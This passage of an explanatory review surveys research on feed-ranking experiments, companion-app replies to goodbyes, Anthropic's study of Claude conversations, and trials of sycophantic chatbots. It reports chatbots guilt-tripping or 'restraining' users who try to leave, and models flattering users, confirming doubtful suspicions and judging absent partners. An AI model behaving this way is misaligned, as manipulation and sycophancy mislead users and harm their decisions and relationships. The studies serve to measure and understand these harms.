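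Across all five methods, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. But the study had ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance of a result this strong on at least one of ten independent measures. The finding is more believable because the experiment on X had a result in the same direction.

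The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. People also reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covers meaningful connections, useful learning and upsetting content. This result is statistically stronger than the fall in polarisation. Most of the decline came from the rankings that added news or posts that defied stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and news can be depressing. The ranking that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation without clearly worsening people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

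Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7%) on Facebook and 0.2 minutes (about 11%) on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%) on X. The percentages are relative to average use in the experiment. These overall figures nearly match the combined results for the first two rankings in the table, so they may not cover all five. A simple average of the five gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X, which is less than half the reported gain on X.

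Time spent on X could rise only if the normal ranking wasn't already maximising it. The company may have been pursuing other goals, such as replies, or its ranking may have been poor. Stray and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a platform has to give up engagement to do less harm.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Browser extensions can change what users see without the platform's software detecting the change. In the toxicity experiment, the sites kept serving the same amount of toxic content even though users no longer saw it. By contrast, a company that changes its own feed also changes the data its recommender is trained on, which can undo a well-meant measure.

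Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied such a case on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has over 400 million daily users. For a week in spring 2022, the company promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. It randomly chose a tenth of its users for the campaign. Between 1am and 5am, the software added a bonus, b, to the reminder's score for these users until they had received one:

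score = usual score + b

Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the chosen users, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers' explanation goes as follows, with invented scores:

1. A video needs a score of 0.60 to enter Mei's feed. The recommender underestimates her interest in celebrities and gives their videos 0.55, so she rarely sees any. She can't watch what she isn't offered, and the system gets too little evidence to correct its mistake.
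2. During the campaign, a bonus of 0.10 lifts a reminder to 0.65, and it appears in her feed at 2am.
3. Mei likes the actor and watches to the end.
4. The recommender treats this as evidence of interest and raises its estimate for celebrity videos in general.
5. The bonus ends, but ordinary celebrity videos now score 0.65 without it. They replace videos that Mei liked less, and she stays up later.

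The recommender used the fact that people had watched a celebrity, but not the message about sleep. In support of this explanation, Luo and colleagues found that the system recommended more celebrity-related content after the campaign than before. The explanation also accounts for why the effect outlasted the reminders, which annoyance or novelty alone would not.

The size of the effect is still surprising. Only 18.5% of the chosen users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the whole increase came from that difference of 16 percentage points, each additional person reached must have added about 90% of the average user's late-night use to their own. These people were awake at 2am, so they probably used the app at night more than average. That makes the increase less extreme, but it is still large for one short video.

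The users may also have welcomed the change. Luo and colleagues describe it as the recommender correcting an error and matching people with videos they prefer. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the experiment doesn't establish whether the new videos were more valuable or only more moreish. Measuring sleep would have helped to tell. The experiment does show that a message against overuse can generate training data that leads to more use when the ranking goal stays the same.

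### How much profit and social benefit conflict

The table compares the main results. The warmth figures are not strictly comparable because Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap between feelings about the two parties.

| Change to the feed | Effect on people | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts hidden (742 users) | Own posts 25–30% less toxic on Facebook and Twitter | Facebook −9%, YouTube −7%, Twitter unclear |
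| Toxic posts hidden (664 users) | Anxiety and depression +0.15 standard deviations | – |
| Partisan hostility moved down (727 users) | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | X unclear |
| Five alternative rankings (9,386 users) | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower, experiences slightly worse | Facebook −7%, Reddit −11%, X +11% |
| Sleep reminders (200,000 users) | Late-night use +15% | Overall +2% |

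The conflict seems to depend on both the platform and the change. Of the experiments in the table with results on usage, the two that covered Facebook found that people spent less time there, while none of the three that covered X found a clear overall drop in usage. Facebook's own data showed no fall in activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, so some improvements may not reduce it.

A 7% drop in time spent would be serious for a single company. If Meta's revenue fell by 7% from its 2025 level, the company would lose about $14 billion a year, nearly eight times the average annual cost of its settlement with the American states. The true figure could be far lower, because revenue may not fall in proportion to time and none of these experiments changed Instagram or Facebook's phone app. But the possible loss helps explain why a manager might reject a change that looks small when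 measured in minutes. The loss looks much smaller for the industry as a whole. In the trial of alternative rankings, total time on the three platforms fell by only about 2%, a drop barely distinguishable from zero.

Small effects on attitudes can still matter when a platform has many users. Suppose polarisation follows a bell curve among 100 million people, and the most hostile 2.3% are those more than two standard deviations above the average. Moving everyone down by 0.027 standard deviations would be too small a change to notice in a friend, but it would take about 140,000 people out of that group, or 6% of it. Side effects scale in the same way, so a small rise in loneliness or bad experiences would also reach millions.

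Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, since the people who write posts would adapt too. But some would game the new ranking, and a formula that gives points for compassion and personal stories would be easy to exploit with made-up stories.

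## Observations of deployed chatbots and surveys of their users

Outside researchers can't easily change a commercial chatbot's replies the way they can rearrange a feed with a browser extension, so most have recorded how chatbots behave, or surveyed users and looked for patterns in the answers. The companies hold the conversations, and researchers at Anthropic have analysed a large sample from its chatbot, Claude.

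### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched the records of three chatbots for phrases such as "gtg" and found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations. Among very long conversations, the share could exceed half. A farewell is useful to a company because it shows that the user is about to leave, and the chatbot can still reply.

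The researchers tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o simulated the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The team collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. Two team members judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they found six manipulative tactics.

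| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on chatting | 3% |

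The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies, at 59% and 57%, followed by Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). These five averaged 37%. The sixth app, Flourish, had none, and including it would lower the average to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation and, unlike the others, sold no premium extras at the time.

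Some of these replies are much worse than others. A host might well say "You're leaving already?" to a guest, and the audit did not measure how often people say such things to each other. If every reply in that category were harmless, the rate for the five apps could fall to about 25%. That would still be a high rate of guilt and pressure after only four messages.

### What keeps people talking after goodbye

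De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a single exchange with an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

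| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time (seconds) | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The largest reported effect was up to 14 times more engagement, or about three extra messages and 80 extra seconds. The multiple is so large because people who received a neutral reply hardly ever wrote again.

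Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a chatbot's manipulative farewell. In 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% the person replied politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. One participant in the restraint group suggested talking again after eight that evening.

Hinting at something left unsaid kept people in the conversation by making them curious. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry, which led them to write more but not stay longer, a pattern consistent with sending a quick complaint. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after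 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

However, the experiments don't show that manipulation itself keeps people in a conversation. The neutral reply wished the user a peaceful day, which ends the exchange, whereas the most effective reply promised something without saying what it was, and most people would ask. The researchers didn't test an innocent question, such as whether the user had found their keys, which might have kept people almost as long.

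The results on whether people wanted to stop using the app are more informative about a company's incentives. People rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Restraint, neediness and pressure also made them more inclined to abandon the app and to warn others about it. The fear-of-missing-out message had neither effect, although it kept people talking longest. A company that tested farewells by session length alone could choose any of the five. If it also tracked retention, it might drop restraint and keep the fear-of-missing-out message. Commercial pressure could therefore remove the crudest manipulation while rewarding the kind that users mind least. This is a guess about real behaviour, because people who say they would leave an imaginary app may not leave one they use every day.

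### Whether companies trained chatbots to do this

An audit of a chatbot's behaviour doesn't reveal its cause. A company might have trained the chatbot to prolong conversations or told it to in a system prompt. But the model may also have learned clinginess from fiction and human conversation, or be playing a clingy character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters shown on screen in the apps. A character written as a jealous boyfriend would object to a goodbye regardless of what the company rewarded in training.

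Two features of the results are evidence against deliberate fine-tuning. First, Chai, the company that openly selected replies by whether users would keep writing, had the lowest rate of the five. However, the researchers reached its chatbots through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app, and Chai's published account of its training dates from 2023. Second, the two tactics most common in the apps did least to keep people chatting in the experiment, while the two that kept people longest were the rarest of the five tested. Tuning farewells by A/B test would probably have produced the opposite pattern, unless people who have used a companion for months respond differently from people new to it.

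Flourish's clean record fits the idea that business models matter. But Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways, including its purpose and characters, so one app can't establish the cause. The experiments support the argument against engagement optimisation more strongly than the audit does, because they show that a company selecting for longer conversations would be rewarded for these tactics.

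### A week of conversations with Claude

Audits with simulated users can't show how often real people run into trouble. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, approached that question with 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone away from the facts or from their own values:

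- *Reality distortion.* The chatbot confirms a false or doubtful belief, for instance that a user's colleagues are spying on them.
- *Value judgement distortion.* The user leaves a moral judgement to the chatbot, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion.* The user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages, and follows its instructions without much thought.

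A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on each count as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised them so the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages. They call what they measured "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user did next.

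Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases.

The overall rate is low partly because people use Claude so much for programming. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. Some other topics carried considerably more risk, with rates of about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% each for health and for society and culture.

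In the reality-distortion cases, Claude mostly agreed, often emphatically, with what the user already believed, and seldom invented things. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In the value-judgement cases, users asked who was right and Claude told them. It described partners, who had no chance to reply, as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and some users decided to end relationships on that basis.

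Other users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, and Claude supplied it, along with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending. A few came back to say they regretted sending the message because it hadn't sounded like them. There were signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true figures are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

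The ratings are less precise than these decimals make them look. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who marked every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The model was also an Anthropic model rating the conduct of other Anthropic models. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions to the model, so another company could run the same analysis on its own chatbot.

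### What users thought of those conversations

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that the user had acted, or judged another person, against their own values. These signs often included an expression of regret.

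Training a chatbot directly on these ratings could therefore reward it for confirming users' suspicions. If a user comes to believe that a colleague is plotting against them and gives the chatbot a thumbs-up, the training would count that rating, but the colleague cannot rate the conversation.

The ratings don't show that people preferred the distortion itself. A person who asks for agreement may be easier to please than one whose code won't run, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Finding out would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to validating or less validating replies.

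The researchers tested what Anthropic's usual training signal would reward. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 drafts for each. Like Chai, they used best-of-N selection, but their reward model gave higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the highest-scoring draft did not substantially change the share of answers that took over the user's judgement. A company can apparently remove most of the reward for such answers by not relying on raw approval, but this doesn't penalise them.

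Worrying conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, especially after May. The researchers don't attribute the increase to the new models Anthropic released around that time. As chatbots make fewer simple errors, users complain about them less, so personal conversations make up more of the sample. People may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

### Companion use and wellbeing

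Many people who use chatbots for company don't use a companion app. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. In May 2026 it surveyed 1,000 such users. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI, according to a summary by Shimabukuro (2026). The audit of farewells therefore covers a small part of the market.

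In the same survey, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes seemed to want to keep them talking. The second figure measures an impression, since users can't see how a company trained its model, though the respondents were mostly enthusiastic about the product.

The most detailed study of companion use and wellbeing is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat records. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe the chatbot they talked to most. Surveys that ask only why people use an app can therefore miss most companion-like use.

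People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on a wellbeing scale than other equally heavy users. For comparison, single people scored 0.47 points lower than people in relationships. Companionship use was also associated with lower wellbeing when the researchers identified it from people's descriptions of their chatbots or from their chat records.

The researchers report that this gap was larger among heavier users, which sounds as if heavy use made companion users feel worse. Their figures suggest something milder. Among people with other main uses, wellbeing rose by 0.30 points for each standard deviation of extra intensity, a measure that covers time spent and emotional connection. For companion users, the figure was lower by 0.31, which leaves a slope of almost exactly zero:

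0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Heavier and lighter companion users reported about the same wellbeing. Among other users, heavier use was associated with higher wellbeing, so the gap between the two groups widened as use increased.

The result for self-disclosure, or people's willingness to tell chatbots personal things, is more worrying. The same calculation gives 0.08 − 0.38, or −0.30, so companion users who were more open with chatbots did have lower wellbeing. Both results are based on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose. Neither was statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companion users by how they described their chatbots.

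Openness usually goes with better wellbeing in human relationships. Stanford University (2026) reports that Zhang and Zhao suspect several reasons why chatbots differ, including that they can't confide in return and may handle emotional conversations badly. It adds that companies engineer chatbots to keep the interaction going. That may be true, but the study didn't compare chatbots with different training, so it can't show whether engagement optimisation played any part.

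The content of the chats suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people who are distressed or suicidal have more to confide and lower wellbeing to begin with, whatever the chatbot replies. Of the conversations in which people disclosed a lot, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

### Whether loneliness comes first

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low wellbeing could lead people to use companion chatbots, as well as result from using them. Their data make this plausible, since people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship.

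Reverse causation can make a helpful app look harmful. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 people are lonely and score 70 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 30. Half of the lonely people try a companion app, but only one in eight of the others does. The app lowers every user's score by 5, yet users then average 45 and non-users 35.

| | App users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 100, now scoring 65 | 100, scoring 70 |
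| Everyone else | 100, now scoring 25 | 700, scoring 30 |
| Average loneliness | 45 | 35 |

A survey would find app users 10 points lonelier than non-users, although the app had made every one of them less lonely.

The same problem affects a much larger Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that these users were lonelier. Gallup's researchers warn that they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. A bigger sample would measure the 10-point gap in the example more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal that the app had helped.

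Following the same people over time shows which change came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. It found that lonely people may turn to chatbots for company and that doing so may then make them lonelier. If both are right, the surveys reflect a loop in which loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. But even a study like this can't exclude a third cause. For example, a slowly failing marriage could lead someone to talk to a chatbot more in spring and feel lonelier by autumn, without the chatbot causing the loneliness.

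Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbot companions make up for a lack of friends. If they did, having few friends should matter less for people who use them. They found no sign of this. People with small social networks had lower wellbeing, and the difference was about the same whether or not they used chatbots for companionship. This doesn't rule out a benefit for lonely people, because those who turn to companions may already have been worse off than others with equally few friends.

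### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to use a companion, and some of their results favour the apps. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas, Stefano Puntoni and two colleagues report that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. The research included 314 people who talked to a GPT-4-based companion every day for a week. The researchers other than Puntoni later criticised the apps in their farewell audit, which makes the favourable finding more credible because they evidently had no fixed view of the product.

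A user can feel relief after a conversation with a chatbot and still be lonelier a year later. In a parallel from social media, Gallup's survey found that young people who scrolled when they felt lonely rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with a friend in person. But those with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference, according to Gault. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a similar tension in research combining social media data with users' own accounts, and stresses that the effects depend heavily on context.

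The week-long study also tested a different product from those in the audit. Its companion talked to each person for 15 minutes a day and then stopped, while a company that earns money from use has reason to let the conversation continue.

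## Experiments on people given validating answers

The ratings of Claude's conversations couldn't show whether people prefer validation to a more careful answer. To find out, several teams have randomly assigned people to a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel or one that doesn't, then asked them about the quarrel, the other person and the chatbot.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

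In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 widely used language models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. Another model identified the replies that explicitly affirmed the user's action and those that explicitly declined to. The endorsement rate is the share of these replies that affirmed the action.

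| Material | Items | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author most readers blamed | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | – | 47% |

In one Reddit post, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate, according to The Decoder.

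Cheng and colleagues sum up these results as models affirming users "49% more often than humans". Lee (2026) points out in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that the gap is in percentage points, and that the most agreeable model endorsed users 94% of the time. The 49 seems to be the average of the gaps for the three sets of material, which were 48, 51 and 47 points. If the models had instead been 49% more likely than people to endorse a user, their rate on the advice questions would have been 58%.

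The rates also leave out every reply that took no clear side. On the advice questions, the typical model gave an explicit verdict in only about 885 of 3,027 replies, so it endorsed the user in roughly a quarter of all its replies. For the harmful statements, it did so in about a tenth. The 51% for Reddit is hard to interpret because the researchers chose only posts where readers had blamed the poster, and a model choosing between the two verdicts at random would have endorsed half of them. Judging how well the models distinguish right from wrong would also require their verdicts on posters whom readers had cleared.

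The human answers came from strangers, and friends might have been kinder. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science*, raised questions about the study's methods. In their response, Cheng and colleagues conceded that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants. They defended using strangers by arguing that many users see a chatbot as a neutral outsider. Nobody has yet tested whether friends' answers would be closer to the models' answers or further away.

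### What endorsement did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the person who posted, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved.

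The table shows the difference that an endorsing reply made, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source also varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

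The last column is the best guide to ordinary use, because these participants knew the history of the quarrel and had a stake in it. Their average belief that they were in the right was about 5.2 after endorsement and 4.2 after criticism. Their willingness to apologise or change something about their own behaviour was about 4.4 after endorsement and 4.9 after criticism. So the endorsing chatbot had a fairly large effect on how people saw the quarrel and a smaller one on what they meant to do about it.

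Endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. Many participants nevertheless described the endorsing chatbot as fair or objective, and those who saw their adviser as objective were more strongly affected. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more, but the reply changed their judgement by about the same amount whoever they thought had written it. Labelling advice as AI-written would therefore probably do little to protect people.

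### The missing neutral reply

These experiments compare endorsement with criticism, so they can't show which of the two changed people's minds. Endorsement would account for the whole difference if people who had talked to nobody would have rated themselves 4.2 for being in the right, but for none of it if they would have rated themselves 5.2, since criticism would then have made people reconsider. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They had found that people often took a neutral reply as implicit approval.

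In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. For the neutral chatbot, they had GPT-4o draft each reply without instructions to take a side, then used a second step to remove any remaining approval. In an experiment on 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. In a longer trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one.

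Both results suggest that criticism accounted for much of the effect in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. They aren't conclusive, because someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

The comparison with criticism is still useful to a company deciding which chatbot to release. If commercial models already endorse users about as often as the sycophantic version did in the live experiment, people who consult them are missing the second thoughts that a franker adviser would have prompted.

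### Three weeks of agreement

The longer trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best evidence on repeated use. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, so that agreement could do real harm. The results may therefore exaggerate the effect of agreement in everyday use.

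| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with the neutral one |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social life (1 to 7) | 5.51 against 5.70 |
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points smaller |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference |

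The drop in social satisfaction is about 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends and relatives seem like harder work. A separate experiment on 592 people fits this idea. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them, and were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

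That last result could matter more than the others if it keeps people from asking a friend who would disagree. But participants in the three-week trial reported spending as much time with others as before, so any effect on their relationships hadn't yet changed how often they saw people. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome. Because the group without a chatbot didn't answer the weekly surveys, the trial can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives or the neutral one made them more satisfied.

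The finding on self-ratings conflicts with an earlier preprint, which reported that sycophantic chatbots make people more likely to think they are better than average (PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). Ibrahim and colleagues found only weak evidence of a similar effect, when people compared themselves with others they knew. A brief boost to self-image could fade over three weeks, but the results may also differ because the two teams used different conversations.

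### The chatbot people like and the one that makes them think

In a 2026 study in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Braden Hall and William Hart tested the conflict between pleasing users and helping them. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that they asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

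| | Validating | Challenging | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking and enjoyment | Higher | Lower | Close to validating |
| Wish to use it again | Higher | Lower | – |
| Feeling of having learned something | Lower | Higher | – |
| Length and depth of users' messages | Lower | Higher | Close to validating |

The default chatbot's position is the most useful result because it suggests that people can get validation without asking for it. It also supports the high endorsement rates that Cheng and colleagues measured. Defaults can change, though, and Lee also describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions.

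The experiment is weaker evidence that people learn from being challenged. Participants reported how much they felt they had learned, which doesn't show that they would handle the relationship better a month later. Longer messages may show deeper thought, as Hall and Hart believe, but people also write at length to defend themselves. In the experiments on companion apps, annoyance at a clingy goodbye also made people write more.

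A company that A/B tested the two chatbots might choose the challenging one if it counted the words users typed, but the validating one if it counted how many people came back.

### Whether people do what they say

Most of these outcomes are stated intentions. People who tell researchers that they would use a chatbot again or apologise may not do so.

Participants' letters to the other person in the quarrel offer slightly better evidence about apologies. Among those who had read or heard criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. But writing a letter for a study is much easier than apologising in person to someone who is angry. If 40% of the people who admit fault on paper go on to apologise in person (an invented figure), endorsement prevents 10 apologies per 100 quarrels instead of 25. The gap would shrink further if some people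 apologised on paper only because the chatbot had just told them they should.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing whether people return. They let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels and choose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one was the choice of 54.6%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In the three-week trial, however, people were about equally likely to finish whichever chatbot they used. This is a weak test of loyalty, because participants earned a bonus for completing all 12 sessions.

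People also don't always choose what they rate highest. In research by Joshua Wenger and colleagues, participants chose to receive empathy from a human rather than ChatGPT 57% to 62% of the time, even though people rated the AI's replies as more empathetic (Michael Inzlicht's *The AI empathy paradox*).

Evidence from real products is mixed. The sycophantic GPT-4o reportedly brought people back more often, but so did Slingshot AI's "Honest over agreeable" prompt. The experiments make it plausible that validation brings people back, but the size of the effect probably depends on the product and on what people want from it.

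### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured actual use. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

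The trial is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely, but its findings rest on very different footings.

| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4 | Random assignment |
| For the same time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users | Random assignment, then an adjustment for time |
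| Heavier users were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot | Correlation |
| Loneliness and time with other people both fell over the four weeks | Before and after, with no group without a chatbot |

The first row is the clearest evidence about engagement. Spoken replies take longer to hear than written ones take to read, so the fairer comparison is between the two voices. People used the more engaging voice 11% longer than the other. People given the engaging voice and a free choice of topic were also the largest group among the heaviest tenth of users (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*).

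The result in the second row is less certain than it looks. The voice affected how long people talked, so comparing people who talked for equal times removes part of the effect the random assignment was meant to measure. The differences in loneliness were also tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to heavier or lighter use, such as talking for 20 minutes instead of five. They accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but loneliness that grew during the trial could still have led to heavier use. They also say that the fall in average loneliness could reflect the season or the holidays.

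The trial also didn't vary validation. The engaging voice was more expressive, but the researchers didn't tell it to take the user's side, so the results can't confirm or contradict those of Cheng and colleagues.

Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users outside the trial, comparing a random sample of people who used its voice mode with some of the heaviest users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The survey appeared as an optional pop-up, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer.

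In an automated analysis of conversations from about 6,000 heavy users, most users rarely showed signs of emotional attachment or distress, but a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. A trial whose participants talked for an average of 5.3 minutes a day is likely to include few people like that.

### When validation helps

Some people come to a chatbot blaming themselves for something that isn't their fault. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* describes how shame makes questions such as "Am I the problem?" hard to ask a friend. Suppose a man's partner reads his messages every night and calls him secretive for changing his passcode. If he asks whether he should apologise, a chatbot that always challenges users could push him towards apologising for wanting privacy.

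The experiments provide little evidence about users who were in the right. For the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues used only cases in which most readers thought the person was in the wrong, so criticism was usually justified. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right. Less willingness to make amends is a bad result if the user owes somebody an apology, but a good one otherwise.

Validation can also be useful when it changes nothing. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* studied a chatbot for coping with stress. One participant found it useful to hear that they had already tried everything they could. Another received "lots of validation" and thought the chatbot might have done better to challenge them.

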